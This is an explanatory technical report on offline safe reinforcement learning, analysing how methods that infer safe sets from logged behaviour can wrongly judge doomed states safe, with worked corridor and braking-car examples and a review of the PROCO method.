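# Overconfident Judgments That a Safe Course of Action Exists, When Safety Is Learned Only from Logged Behaviour

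## What does it mean to infer from a log that a safe way forward exists?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying anything out. This record, called a log, lists the states that arose, what the operator did in each and what followed. It might come from a hospital's treatment files, a fleet of cars with human drivers or the controller of a chemical plant. Whatever chose the logged actions, whether a person, a machine or a mixture of the two, is called the behaviour policy. Logs are useful where mistakes have serious consequences, because the system does not have to make those mistakes while it learns. However, nobody can add to the log if it turns out to lack information the system needs.

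One such question is whether some course of action from the present state avoids failure from now on. The answer depends on every possible future from that state, including futures that no logged action led to.

### States that have not failed and states that are doomed

LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the simple example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but it will, whatever the controller does with the brakes or the steering. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as a state from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the system follows. This report uses the broader term "doomed state", since the failure need not be a collision.

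A car two metres from the wall will obviously crash, but cases further back are harder to recognise. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) considers a car that can brake at no more than 10 m/s², so it needs v²/20 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, that is 38.6 metres. A car 38 metres from the wall at that speed therefore cannot avoid hitting it either, yet for more than a second it keeps producing records in which nothing has gone wrong. At half the speed, it would need less than ten metres to stop. A log typically marks the collision but not the moment it became unavoidable, so a method has to infer that moment from the collision.

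### The claim in mathematical form

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action, and a reward for doing well at the task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability distribution over actions, in each state.

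Most earlier work treats safety as a constraint on average cost, so the policy may sometimes act unsafely as long as the expected total cost per run does not exceed a limit. For example, a limit of 1 allows a policy that incurs no cost in 99 runs and a cost of 100 in the hundredth. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that this is unacceptable where a single violation can be a disaster, so they use a hard constraint, which must hold at every step.

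To state a hard constraint, take a function h that is zero or negative while the state is acceptable and positive once it has failed. For the car, h is minus the distance to the wall. The feasibility value of a state s is then

V(s) = min over policies of the maximum over time t of h(s_t), starting from s.

Each policy produces a path from s, and V(s) is the lowest worst value of h that any policy can achieve along its path. If V(s) is zero or below, at least one policy avoids failure for ever and s is a feasible state. If V(s) is positive, every policy eventually fails. For the braking car, V = −d + v²/20, where d is the distance to the wall. At 100 km/h and 50 metres from the wall, the value is −11.4, so the car can stop with 11.4 metres to spare. At the same speed and two metres from the wall, it is +36.6.

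The safe set is the set of all feasible states. Recent work still uses this definition, including *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), but some papers use the terms differently. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a state safe if it satisfies the constraint now, and reserves "feasible" for states that can keep satisfying it. Its "safe set" therefore includes the car that has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

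When outcomes are partly random, one policy can produce many paths from the same state. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) therefore consider the lowest probability any policy can achieve of ever violating the constraint, and they count a state as safe only if that probability is zero. No finite log can show that a probability is exactly zero.

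### Building the safe set by removal

If someone knows where every action leads, they can find the safe set with a classical procedure. It starts with all states that have not failed and removes each state that has no action leading back into the set. This may leave other states without such an action, because their only ones led to the states just removed, so the procedure repeats the removal step until a round removes nothing.

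Suppose a robot is in a corridor of six cells, with a wall at the left end and a pit, cell 6, at the right. It can go back (one cell left) or forward (one cell right), and going back in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Cells 4 and 5 are an icy slope where the wheels have no grip, so the robot slides one cell toward the pit whichever action it takes. Let h be the cell number minus 5.

| Cell | h | Back leads to | Forward leads to | Removed | V |
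|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1 | 2 | never | −4 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 | never | −3 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 4 | never | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | 5 | 5 | round 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | round 1 | 1 |
| 6 (pit) | 1 | 6 | 6 | not in the starting set | 1 |

The starting set is cells 1 to 5. Round 1 removes cell 5, because both of its actions end in the pit. Cell 4 leads to cell 5, which is still in the set during round 1, so cell 4 stays until round 2. Round 3 removes nothing. Cell 3 has a bad action, but it stays because a cell needs only one good action. The safe set is cells 1, 2 and 3.

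After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the system can avoid failure for k more steps. Stopping early therefore keeps states from which failure is unavoidable, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. Yang and colleagues show this on the braking car, using a controller that checks a limited number of 0.1-second steps ahead. With only a few steps, it accepts states from which a crash is already certain, but with ten, the states it accepts almost match the true safe set.

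The procedure goes back at least to *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972), which describes it for a system under unknown disturbances. A state stays in the set if there is a control that works for every disturbance in a given range. With finitely many states and actions, the procedure ends after finitely many rounds. With infinitely many, it can go wrong because a state may survive any finite number of steps but not survive forever. Bertsekas rules this out with a compactness condition, and Wang and Zhang prove convergence for their probabilistic version under similar assumptions.

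An equivalent method computes V directly from the equation V(s) = max{h(s), min over actions of V(next state)}. Both methods need the two "leads to" columns of the table. Nobody has these columns in full for a real machine, and Yang and colleagues note that the computation needed for an exact solution on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Researchers are therefore interested in learning the answer from a log, but a log contains only some of the entries, and the minimum must still be taken over all actions.

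### Evidence for a claim that something exists

Cell 3 belongs to the safe set because of a single entry, in which back leads to cell 2. If every operator in the log had driven forward from cell 3, the cell would still be safe, but no record would show it.

A state is feasible if there exists a safe way forward from it, so one good example can establish feasibility. Suppose a logged run in a deterministic corridor goes from cell 3 to 2 to 1, and the robot then moves once more against the wall and stays in cell 1. This proves that cell 3 is feasible, because the robot can repeat the last move forever. A run that merely ends without incident proves less. As Wang and Zhang point out, k safe transitions prove safety only for k steps. Establishing that a state is doomed takes much more evidence, since every available action has to fail. A logged crash is not enough, because a different action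 might have prevented it. For example, a driver who is 30 metres from a wall at 20 m/s and never brakes will crash, even though braking would have stopped the car with ten metres to spare.

Offline reinforcement learning theory makes a similar distinction between two conditions on the data a learner needs to earn high reward. All-policy coverage requires the log to represent whatever any policy might do. This is rarely realistic. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives the example of Go, where almost every combination of state and action is reachable under some policy, so the data requirement grows with the size of the whole state space. Single-policy coverage requires only that the log represent one good policy well, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that this can suffice for a learner that uses cautious estimates. A similar distinction should apply to safety, since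 a log needs to cover only one safe way out of a state to confirm that the state is feasible, but must cover every possible way out to show that it is infeasible.

A log's coverage can have gaps in states, actions or outcomes. It lacks states if, for example, no car in it ever came within 40 metres of a wall at motorway speed. It lacks actions if cars did get that close at that speed but none braked hard. It lacks outcomes if drivers did brake hard there, but never when the road was icy.

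The usual measure deals with states and actions together. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses a concentrability coefficient, which in its common form is the largest ratio between how often a policy would visit a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. If emergency braking makes up 2% of what a policy does and 0.01% of the log, the ratio for that pair is 200. If the log has no emergency braking, the ratio is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most important version of the coefficient can't be computed exactly from the data, because it depends on the best policy, which nobody knows beforehand. A low ratio also doesn't guarantee that the log includes a pair's rare outcomes, since that depends on how many records there are and how rare the outcomes are.

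### Two ways to be wrong

A false safe verdict is a judgment that a state or action is safe when it is not. Suppose the corridor's log contains no attempt to go back in cell 4, and a method assumes that going back works there because it works in cells 2 and 3. Cell 4 then seems to have a way out, so the method keeps it in the estimated safe set, which is the set it infers from the log. A robot that relies on this estimate can drive onto the ice.

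A false unsafe verdict is a judgment that a safe state or action is unsafe. Suppose another method counts only logged actions, and the log contains no actions from cell 1 and only "back" from cells 2 and 3. The method first removes cell 1 because the log shows no way to stay in the set from there. It then removes cell 2, because its only logged action leads to cell 1, and cell 3, because its only logged action leads to cell 2. The estimated safe set is empty, although half the corridor is safe. False unsafe verdicts usually do less harm than crashes, but a hospital system that rejects every treatment does not protect the patient.

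Wang and Zhang observe that the removal procedure never restores a wrongly removed state, and its loss can cause other states to be removed too, whereas a wrongly kept state can still be removed in a later round. Later rounds can correct an error in one round's estimate, but if the method mispredicts where an action leads, as with cell 4 above, every round will repeat the mistake.

### Twenty records without a failure

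Both errors are possible even without a corridor. In the smallest such case, the log records an action 20 times in some state, and none of the 20 led to failure. How risky is the action?

The plug-in estimate treats the frequencies in the log as the true probabilities, so it gives 0/20 = 0. Surgeons can be tempted to make the same estimate when they report a series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that an event absent from a series can still happen.

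How large could the risk be? Let p be the true probability of failure, and suppose that the 20 trials are independent and share the same p. Each trial passes without failure with probability 1 − p, so all n of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, find the upper limit by setting this probability equal to a small number α and solving for p:

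(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 0.05 and n = 20, the exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 20 would occur less than one time in twenty. The bound is the highest rate that the records do not rule out at this confidence level, and it does not imply that the true rate is probably near 13.9%. The ambiguity sets discussed later build on the same idea of considering every possibility that the records have not ruled out.

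The bound falls slowly as clean records accumulate. It is 95% after one record, 45.1% after five and 3.0% after 100, and getting it below 1% takes 299. The bound also holds only if the records are independent. Twenty records from one dry afternoon with one driver provide much less evidence than 20 from different days.

A Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior distribution for p and updates it on the data, gives a similar figure if the prior is uniform. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give 13.3% for 20 trials. But they show that other commonly used priors, all supposedly neutral, can push the figure arbitrarily close to zero, because with so few data the result depends heavily on the prior.

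They also object to feeding an upper bound into further calculations as though that were automatically cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the "conservative" upper bound on the test's false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8%; using their best estimate of that rate from all the available information, it was 5.3%, so the upper bound understated her risk. For the safe set, this problem can be avoided as long as the uncertain number is a probability of immediate failure, because raising it can only remove states from the set. When the uncertainty is about which state comes next, someone first has to work out which of the possible next states is the bad one.

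If an action's true failure rate is 5%, a log of 20 records will still show no failures 36% of the time, and a method that relies on the plug-in estimate will then wrongly judge the action safe. If the true rate is zero, a method that requires an upper bound below 1% will reject the harmless action until it has 279 more records, which a fixed log cannot provide. With no records at all, the plug-in estimate is undefined (0/0) and the upper bound is 100%, so the verdict depends entirely on the method's assumptions.

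## Why can thin data make an unsafe state look safe?

A risky action can have a clean record by luck, as the previous section showed. Luck is even more likely to mislead a method that judges a whole state, because the method counts the state as safe if any one of the available actions seems to work. The method can also go wrong by estimating the values of actions that nobody tried, by averaging crashes with harmless outcomes, and by discounting failures far in the future. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

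### The luckiest of ten records

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each of which fails 5% of the time, and the log holds 20 independent records of each. The chance that a given action has no recorded failures is 0.95^20 = 35.8%. The chance that all ten have at least one is (1 − 0.358)^10 = 1.2%, so at least one action looks perfect in 98.8% of such logs. A method that treats observed failure rates as the true rates and searches for a safe action will then find one and classify the state as safe.

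The table repeats the calculation for larger logs. The last column gives the average logged failure rate of whichever action looks safest. The true rate is always 5%.

| Records per action | One given action has a clean record | At least one of ten has a clean record | Observed rate of the safest-looking action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.8% | 98.8% | 0.06% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 55% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
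| 200 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 2.8% |

With 200 records per action, an action is very unlikely to show no failures by luck, but the observed failure rate of the safest-looking action is still only a little more than half its true rate. If a method accepts any action with an observed failure rate of 3% or less, it will accept a given action 12% of the time, but it will accept at least one of the ten 73% of the time.

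This is a case of the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The choice introduces the bias, because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too favourable. Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods before choosing.

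In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper's simulation results, the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. Doomed states are therefore a bad case, because all of their actions lead to failure and none stands out as better.

Selection can also do harm in a feasible state, where a safe action does exist. If one of the ten actions never fails and the other nine each fail 5% of the time, then with 20 records per action, an average of about three of the nine unsafe actions will have no recorded failures. A method that picks at random among the actions with no recorded failures will choose the safe one only 28% of the time.

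### Values for actions nobody tried

Most real systems have too many states and actions for anyone to count outcomes separately for each pair. Methods instead train a neural network to predict Q(s,a), the feasibility value if the system takes action a in state s and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Zheng and colleagues train theirs with the update

Q(s,a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over a' of Q(s',a')}.

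Here s' is the next recorded state, a' ranges over the actions available in that state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to learn from records of a real car in extreme manoeuvres.

With γ = 1, the update reduces to the exact equation from the previous section, but that equation has too many solutions. In the corridor with the icy slope, a value of 7 in every cell satisfies it, because max{h, 7} is 7 everywhere, so a learner that started with these values would never change them. With γ below 1, there is only one solution, and each full round of updates shrinks the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*,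 interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

The minimum over a' is unreliable when the data come from a log, because it covers every action in s', including those the log never recorded there. The network estimates a value for these actions too, but training never corrected those estimates against data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

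The corridor shows how the error spreads. As before, the log contains no attempt to go back while on the ice (cells 4 and 5), so a method may wrongly assume that going back works there. Suppose the log covers everything else and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore.

1. Going back has the values −3 and −2 in cells 2 and 3, so a network that continues the pattern predicts −1 for cell 4. The true value is +1.
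2. The minimum in cell 4 picks this −1 over the correct +1 for driving forward, so cell 4 looks feasible.
3. The update for driving forward from cell 3 now gives max{−2, −1} = −1. The log contains this action and correctly shows that it leads to cell 4, but the method still judges it safe.

If the ice also covered cell 3, so that both of its actions led to cell 4, the method would label cell 3 feasible despite having complete records of it. A well-covered state can therefore be misjudged if coverage is poor further along the path. Fujimoto and colleagues give a formula for how this kind of error spreads in ordinary reward learning. Part of the error for a state and action comes from the mismatch between logged and true transition frequencies, and the rest is γ times the expected error one step later. With γ = 0.99, an error 100 steps ahead still contributes 37% of its original size.

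They also tested how much damage this does by training DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on logs from a simulated hopping robot. In one test, two agents learned from the same records, but only one of them produced those records by acting. The other did far worse in every trial. In another test, the agent learned from a million logged steps by an expert. It soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

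Those experiments were about reward, where a learner takes a maximum, so errors make untried actions look too rewarding. A feasibility learner takes the minimum of a measure of danger, so errors make untried actions look too safe. Jiang and colleagues call this "out-of-distribution optimistic bias".

This can happen even if the network's estimates are not optimistic on average. If ten actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low. Suppose the true value is +1 for all ten, so that the state is doomed, and the standard deviation is 1. Each estimate has a 16% chance of wrongly falling below zero, but the minimum has an 82% chance. In practice, a network tends to make similar errors for similar actions, so ten actions may behave more like three or four independent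 ones. But if the action is a continuous steering angle, the minimum is taken over far more than ten actions.

If a system that can still act in the world overrates an untried action, it will try the action, see what happens and correct its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such errors can even be useful in that setting, because they encourage exploration. A system that learns only from a fixed log can't try the action, so it never corrects the error.

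A table doesn't generalise from similar cases as a network does, but it can still make unlogged actions look safe. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a table-based learner trained on a fixed log treats each unlogged action as if it led to an end state worth that action's initial table value. If a feasibility table starts with zeros, where zero means feasible, every unlogged action stays marked as feasible, and so does every state with at least one unlogged action.

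Actions with only a few records can have a milder version of the problem. Training minimises the average squared error over the log, which depends mostly on common situations. If emergency braking makes up 0.01% of the records, an error of 10 on all of them adds as much to the average as an error of 0.1 on everything else. The network can therefore be badly wrong about the action that matters most in an emergency even when its average error is small.

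### One crash among many safe outcomes

Even a log that covers every action can mislead if the same action sometimes ends well and sometimes badly. Many datasets record only whether a state violated the constraint, not by how much. For these, Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in violations, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* uses the same numbers. Both methods fit Q by minimising the squared difference from the right-hand side of the update, so when one action has had several outcomes, the value that minimises the error is their average.

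Take an action that leads to failure with probability p and otherwise to a state that is safe for ever. Leaving the discount aside, its average value is

25p − (1 − p) = 26p − 1.

This value is zero or below whenever p is at most 1/26, or 3.8%. Under a hard constraint, though, any p above zero should rule the action out. An action that crashed once in 30 tries has a value of −0.13, so the method classifies it as safe even though the crash is in the log.

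For a violation label M, the tolerated failure chance is 1/(M + 1). Zheng and colleagues used M = 25, which tolerates a failure chance of up to 3.8%. They found that their algorithm worked best when the average predicted value was near zero, and they chose 25 because it achieved that, not because they considered a 3.8% risk acceptable. In a set of imitation-learning experiments, they used M = 1, which tolerates a failure chance of up to 50%.

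This matters only where outcomes vary. If the dynamics are deterministic and the log records the full state, each action has one outcome and there is nothing to average. But logs often omit something relevant, such as whether the road was icy. Hard braking will then seem to work at random, and averaging over icy and dry days will hide the greater danger on icy ones.

A graded measure of danger can make the error larger if values are averaged before the maximum is taken. Rao and colleagues average in this order. In the sign convention used here, which is the reverse of theirs, they compute max{h(s), average of V(s')}. For example, a state with h = −1 might be equally likely to lead to a next state with a value of −5 or +2. The average is −1.5, so the maximum is −1 and the state counts as feasible, even though half of all attempts end in failure. Taking the maximum for each outcome first gives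 −1 and +2, and their average of +0.5 correctly marks the state as unsafe. Rao and colleagues also include an adversary that chooses the worst disturbance at every step, so the averaging in their method affects only the remaining randomness.

The definition in Jiang and colleagues' car method assumes the worst possible disturbance at each step, such as a patch of slippery road. But the training target uses only the single next state that the log records for each step, which resulted from whichever disturbance happened to occur. The squared error therefore averages over the disturbances the drivers met, and the worst one may be rare or absent.

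### Failures that are far away

The discount factor makes the equation solvable, but it also changes the answer. Keep the labels −1 and 25, and take a state from which failure is certain in exactly t steps, whatever the system does. The failed state has the value 25. One step before it, the update gives (1 − γ)(−1) + γ × 25 = −1 + 26γ. With each further step back, the amount above −1 shrinks by another factor of γ, so

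V = −1 + 26γ^t.

This falls below zero once γ^t is less than 1/26, which happens when t exceeds ln 26 / (−ln γ). Zheng and colleagues use γ = 0.99, for which the limit is about 324 steps, or 32 seconds at ten steps per second. If failure is further away than that, the method classifies the doomed state as feasible. The limit is 30 steps with γ = 0.9 and about 3,256 with γ = 0.999.

A limit of 324 steps is enough for most crashes, which become unavoidable much later than that, but only because the violation label is so much larger than the safe one. With a graded measure, the error can matter within seconds. The car from the previous section, at 100 km/h and d metres from the wall, has an exact feasibility value of 38.6 − d. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 35.0 − d. Between 35.0 and 38.6 metres, the car can no longer avoid the wall, but its discounted value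 is negative, so the state looks safe. With γ = 0.9, the value stays negative until the car is within 16.9 metres. The discounted value is too low because it mixes the final outcome with earlier steps, when the car was still well clear of the wall.

Discounting alone can make a state look safer than it is, but never less safe. The exact value V solves the equation with γ = 1, so it is never below h. Applying the discounted update to V once gives (1 − γ)h(s) + γV(s), which therefore cannot exceed V(s). Lowering the update's input never raises its output, so repeating the update can only lower the result further or leave it unchanged. The repetition converges to the discounted value, which therefore never exceeds V. Every wrong verdict that comes from discounting is thus a false safe verdict.

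Discounting and averaging can also combine to make a state look safe when failure is certain. Suppose a robot stays in the same state until it fails, which happens with probability p at every step, so it will eventually fail. With labels −1 and 25, the value satisfies V = −(1 − γ) + γ[(1 − p)V + 25p], and it is zero or below whenever p is at most (1 − γ)/(25γ). For γ = 0.99, this limit is 1 in 2,475. The limit for a one-off risk was about 1 in 26, so the update does accumulate repeated risk to some extent. But the method would still classify the robot's state as feasible at this limit, even though the robot would fail in about a third of runs of 1,000 steps.

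These errors disappear as γ approaches 1, so it is only in that limit that Rao and colleagues take the sign of their safety value to show whether a state is safe. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe the resulting dilemma, in which stable training needs γ below 1 but accurate values need γ close to 1.

Chen and colleagues measured how often the discounted update mistakes unsafe states for safe ones on a humanoid robot. They learned the safety value of one fixed walking policy, so an unsafe state here means one from which that policy later fails, even if another policy could have saved the robot. In three simulated tasks, the discounted update, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training, classified between 49% and 60% of unsafe states as safe. On the real robot, it misclassified 45% of them when people pushed the robot and 72% when they threw balls at it. Chen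 and colleagues' own method uses the worst danger over many recorded steps before relying on an estimate. It reduced these errors to between 0.2% and 6.5% in simulation, and to 20% and 31% on the real robot.

It is less clear how much of this was due to discounting. Chen and colleagues mainly blame the one-step updates, which carry information about a fall back only one step at a time. An update that has not finished spreading this information makes the same mistake as a removal procedure that stops too early. In support, they report that a one-step variant of their own method, which they describe as undiscounted, does about as badly as the discounted update. But this variant ignores the future with a small probability at each step. At the 1% used in their main settings, it is algebraically identical to the discounted update with γ = 0.99, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of discounting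 from that of one-step updates.

Other ways of discounting do not change whether a state is judged safe. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues multiply the whole measure at time t by a positive factor that shrinks with t. They derive this for reaching a target and note that the case of avoiding failure is analogous. In that case, a state t steps from certain failure has the value 25γ^t, which is positive however large t is. They prove that repeated updates still converge to a single solution, and in their numerical tests the boundary between positive and negative values matched a standard solver's. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) achieves something similar by scoring safe arrival at a base set. Later arrivals score less, but a policy succeeds with positive probability from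 the same states with or without the discount.

Preserving the sign in theory doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. With γ = 0.99, a state 1,000 steps from certain failure has a value of 25γ^1000 ≈ 0.001, while a state that stays safe forever has a value of 0. A very small error in the network's estimate is enough to confuse the two.

### What a larger log would change

If the same operators keep driving in the same way until the log is a hundred times as long, random errors in the estimated failure rates become about ten times smaller, so the selection effect fades. The error for unlogged actions need not shrink. Only records of going back can show whether it works, so a thousand more records of driving forward on the ice would not help. Discounting errors also remain, because the formula −1 + 26γ^t does not depend on the number of records.

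With averaging, more data can make the verdict worse. Suppose an action has a true failure chance of 3%, and each record of it is labelled 25 if it failed and −1 if it didn't. In a log with 20 records of the action, one failure is enough to push the average above zero, so the method correctly rejects the action 46% of the time. With 2,000 records, rejection takes at least 77 failures, but the expected number is 60, so the method rejects the action only about 2% of the time.

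## What does a log leave out when careful operators produced it?

Logs from careful operators contain few failures and few of the actions that might have led to one. Collecting more data from the same operators adds few such examples, because they keep avoiding the same situations. They may also end a run just before it fails, or choose actions using information they never record, and neither habit is visible in the logs.

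### Runs that end just before the crash

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robot data collection in which someone stops the run whenever the robot is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state satisfies the constraint, even though the robot's inertia would soon have caused a collision if no one had intervened.

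Suppose engineers test the braking car from the first section against a movable barrier, which they pull away if the car gets within 30 metres of it at 100 km/h. The car needs 38.6 metres to stop from that speed, so its last logged state is doomed, with a feasibility value of +8.6. But the highest h in the log is −30, which looks like a margin of 30 metres.

If careful operators never commit a violation, a log that labels safe states −1 and violations 25 contains no 25s. A network that predicts −1 everywhere then fits the log perfectly, however long the log is, and classifies every state as feasible.

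Imitating the operators doesn't solve the problem either. Xue and colleagues deleted all violations from the logs of 17 simulated robot tasks and trained a network to copy the remaining behaviour. The network exceeded their safety limit in every task. The remaining data still included states that came just before a violation, and the run continues when the network reaches one.

### Supplying the missing failures

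Xue and colleagues' own method, PROCO, takes the missing knowledge from a verbal description of the hazard. It works in four steps:

1. PROCO trains seven neural networks on the log to predict the next state, and keeps the five that do best on held-out records.
2. A large language model reads a description of the hazard and of the robot's sensor readings, and writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The prompt asks it to be cautious and to label near-violations as unsafe too.
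3. Starting from logged states, PROCO simulates the robot's current policy with some random noise added. It keeps only the simulated runs that the program labels as unsafe. By default, each run lasts a single step.
4. PROCO relabels the log with the program and trains a feasibility value on the log and the simulated failures together. For simulated steps, it uses the worst of the five predicted next states.

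The program must flag every violation in a set of at most 100 known ones, and between 10% and 30% of the states in the log. In one task, a robot had to push a box, and the description defined coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar as unsafe. The language model's first program flagged 2% of the logged states and its second flagged 40%. The third used distances of 0.45 metres for hazards and 0.6 metres for pillars.

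This extra margin helps because the simulator's prediction errors add up with each step, and a doomed state may be many steps from the actual collision. If the program already flags states near the obstacle, the simulator has to predict fewer steps to get from a doomed state to a flagged one.

Xue and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, PROCO's value is positive for every action in every doomed state, as long as the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. The first assumption is that every doomed state leads to failure within a fixed number of steps, H, whatever the system does. With labels of −1 and 25, γ = 0.99 is close enough if H is at most 324, the limit from the previous section. The second assumption is that the ensemble's predictions always include the true next state.

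The theorem rules out false "safe" verdicts but not false "unsafe" ones. For example, an ensemble that predicted every conceivable next state would satisfy the second assumption, but PROCO would then reject almost everything.

Real ensembles are more likely to miss the true next state. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption rarely holds in practice and derive a weaker bound, which loosens as the simulator's error and the number of steps to failure increase. Five networks trained on the same log may also share its gaps. In the corridor with the icy slope, where nobody had tried to go back on the ice, all five could predict that going back works. An accurate description of the pit would not correct this, because it gives PROCO only a definition of failure, not information about where actions lead.

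Xue and colleagues added PROCO to Zheng and colleagues' method and to two other recent methods, LSPC and CAPS. All of them learned from the logs that contained no violations, and PROCO also used 100 known violations per task to check its program. The table gives averages over the 17 tasks, first without PROCO and then with it.

| Base method | Cost | Reward | Tasks within the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
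| Zheng and colleagues | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0 → 15 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 2 → 8 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 1 → 12 |

The cost is the number of violating steps per run divided by ten, and the safety limit is a cost of 1. An average of 0.60 therefore means about six violating steps per run. A hard constraint allows none, and only two of the 17 tasks had a cost that rounds to zero. The gain in safety came with a large loss of reward. In several tasks the reward was close to zero, so some robots may have become safer by hardly attempting the task.

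Removing the simulator from the method raised the cost from 0.60 to 1.27, and removing the request for caution raised it to 1.51. Simulating five steps instead of one raised it to 4.41. Almost all of this last increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn.

Restoring some of the deleted violations helped less than one might expect. With 10% restored, the method of Zheng and colleagues still had an average cost of about 7, compared with about 0.75 when combined with PROCO. Xue and colleagues considered leaving PROCO out reasonable only when all the violations were restored, and then only for someone who values reward over safety.

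These logs, though, came from operators who often violated the constraint, and Xue and colleagues then removed the violations. Many states close to hazards remained, so the simulator could still learn how the robot moves near them. Careful operators who always kept their distance would not have left such records, and the experiments do not show how well PROCO would work without them.

### A hazard missing from the description

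If the description in the box-pushing task mentioned the hazards but not the pillars, the program would label a collision with a pillar as safe. PROCO would also discard any simulated run that ended in such a collision, because it keeps only runs with a labelled violation. The theorem would still hold, but for a definition of failure that excludes pillar collisions.

The check against known violations can reveal the omission if some of them involve pillars. But in Xue and colleagues' examples, the feedback to the language model contains only the share of violations the program caught and an instruction to be more cautious. The model might then widen the margin around the hazards without learning about the pillars. If no program passes within ten attempts, PROCO uses the best one it has. And if there are no known violations, a program that is overcautious about hazards can flag 10% to 30%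 of the log and pass.

Some hazards can't go into the program even if they are in the description. Xue and colleagues note that their approach does not apply when the program would need a variable that can't be inferred from the robot's observations. For example, if the description includes ice but the sensor readings give no sign of it, the program cannot flag the ice.

### What the operators knew but did not record

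Human operators can often see what the sensors miss. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of clinicians, who base decisions partly on how patients look and what they say, little of which ends up in the medical record. An unrecorded factor like this is a hidden confounder if it influences both the choice of action and its outcome. It can make the relationship between actions and outcomes in the log differ from the actual effect of the actions, as *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains.

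Suppose drivers know a shortcut that never fails on dry days but would fail 40% of the time on wet days. Half of all days are dry. The drivers take the shortcut on every dry day and never on a wet one. The log does not record the weather, and it contains no failures, but a policy that always takes the shortcut would fail on 20% of days.

After 1,000 days, the log has 500 clean records of the shortcut, and the 95% upper bound from the first section is 0.6%. After 10,000 days, the bound is 0.06%. The bound is correct for the days on which the drivers chose the shortcut, but it is far too low for the others. A method that applies it to every day therefore becomes more overconfident as the log grows.

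In the previous section, the log contained failures, but averaging over icy and dry days hid the greater danger on icy ones. Here, the log contains no failures because the drivers used good judgment. Caution about rarely logged actions doesn't help, because the drivers take the shortcut on half of all days. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) similarly reports that conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions outside the log, cannot handle hidden confounding in its value estimates.

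In 1990, the economist Charles Manski asked what such data can show without any assumption about how people made their choices. The risk of always taking the shortcut is

P(taken) × (failure rate when taken) + P(not taken) × (failure rate if the drivers had taken it on the other days).

The log provides everything except the last failure rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The risk is therefore between 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0% and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 50%. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) uses the same formulas for hospital patients.

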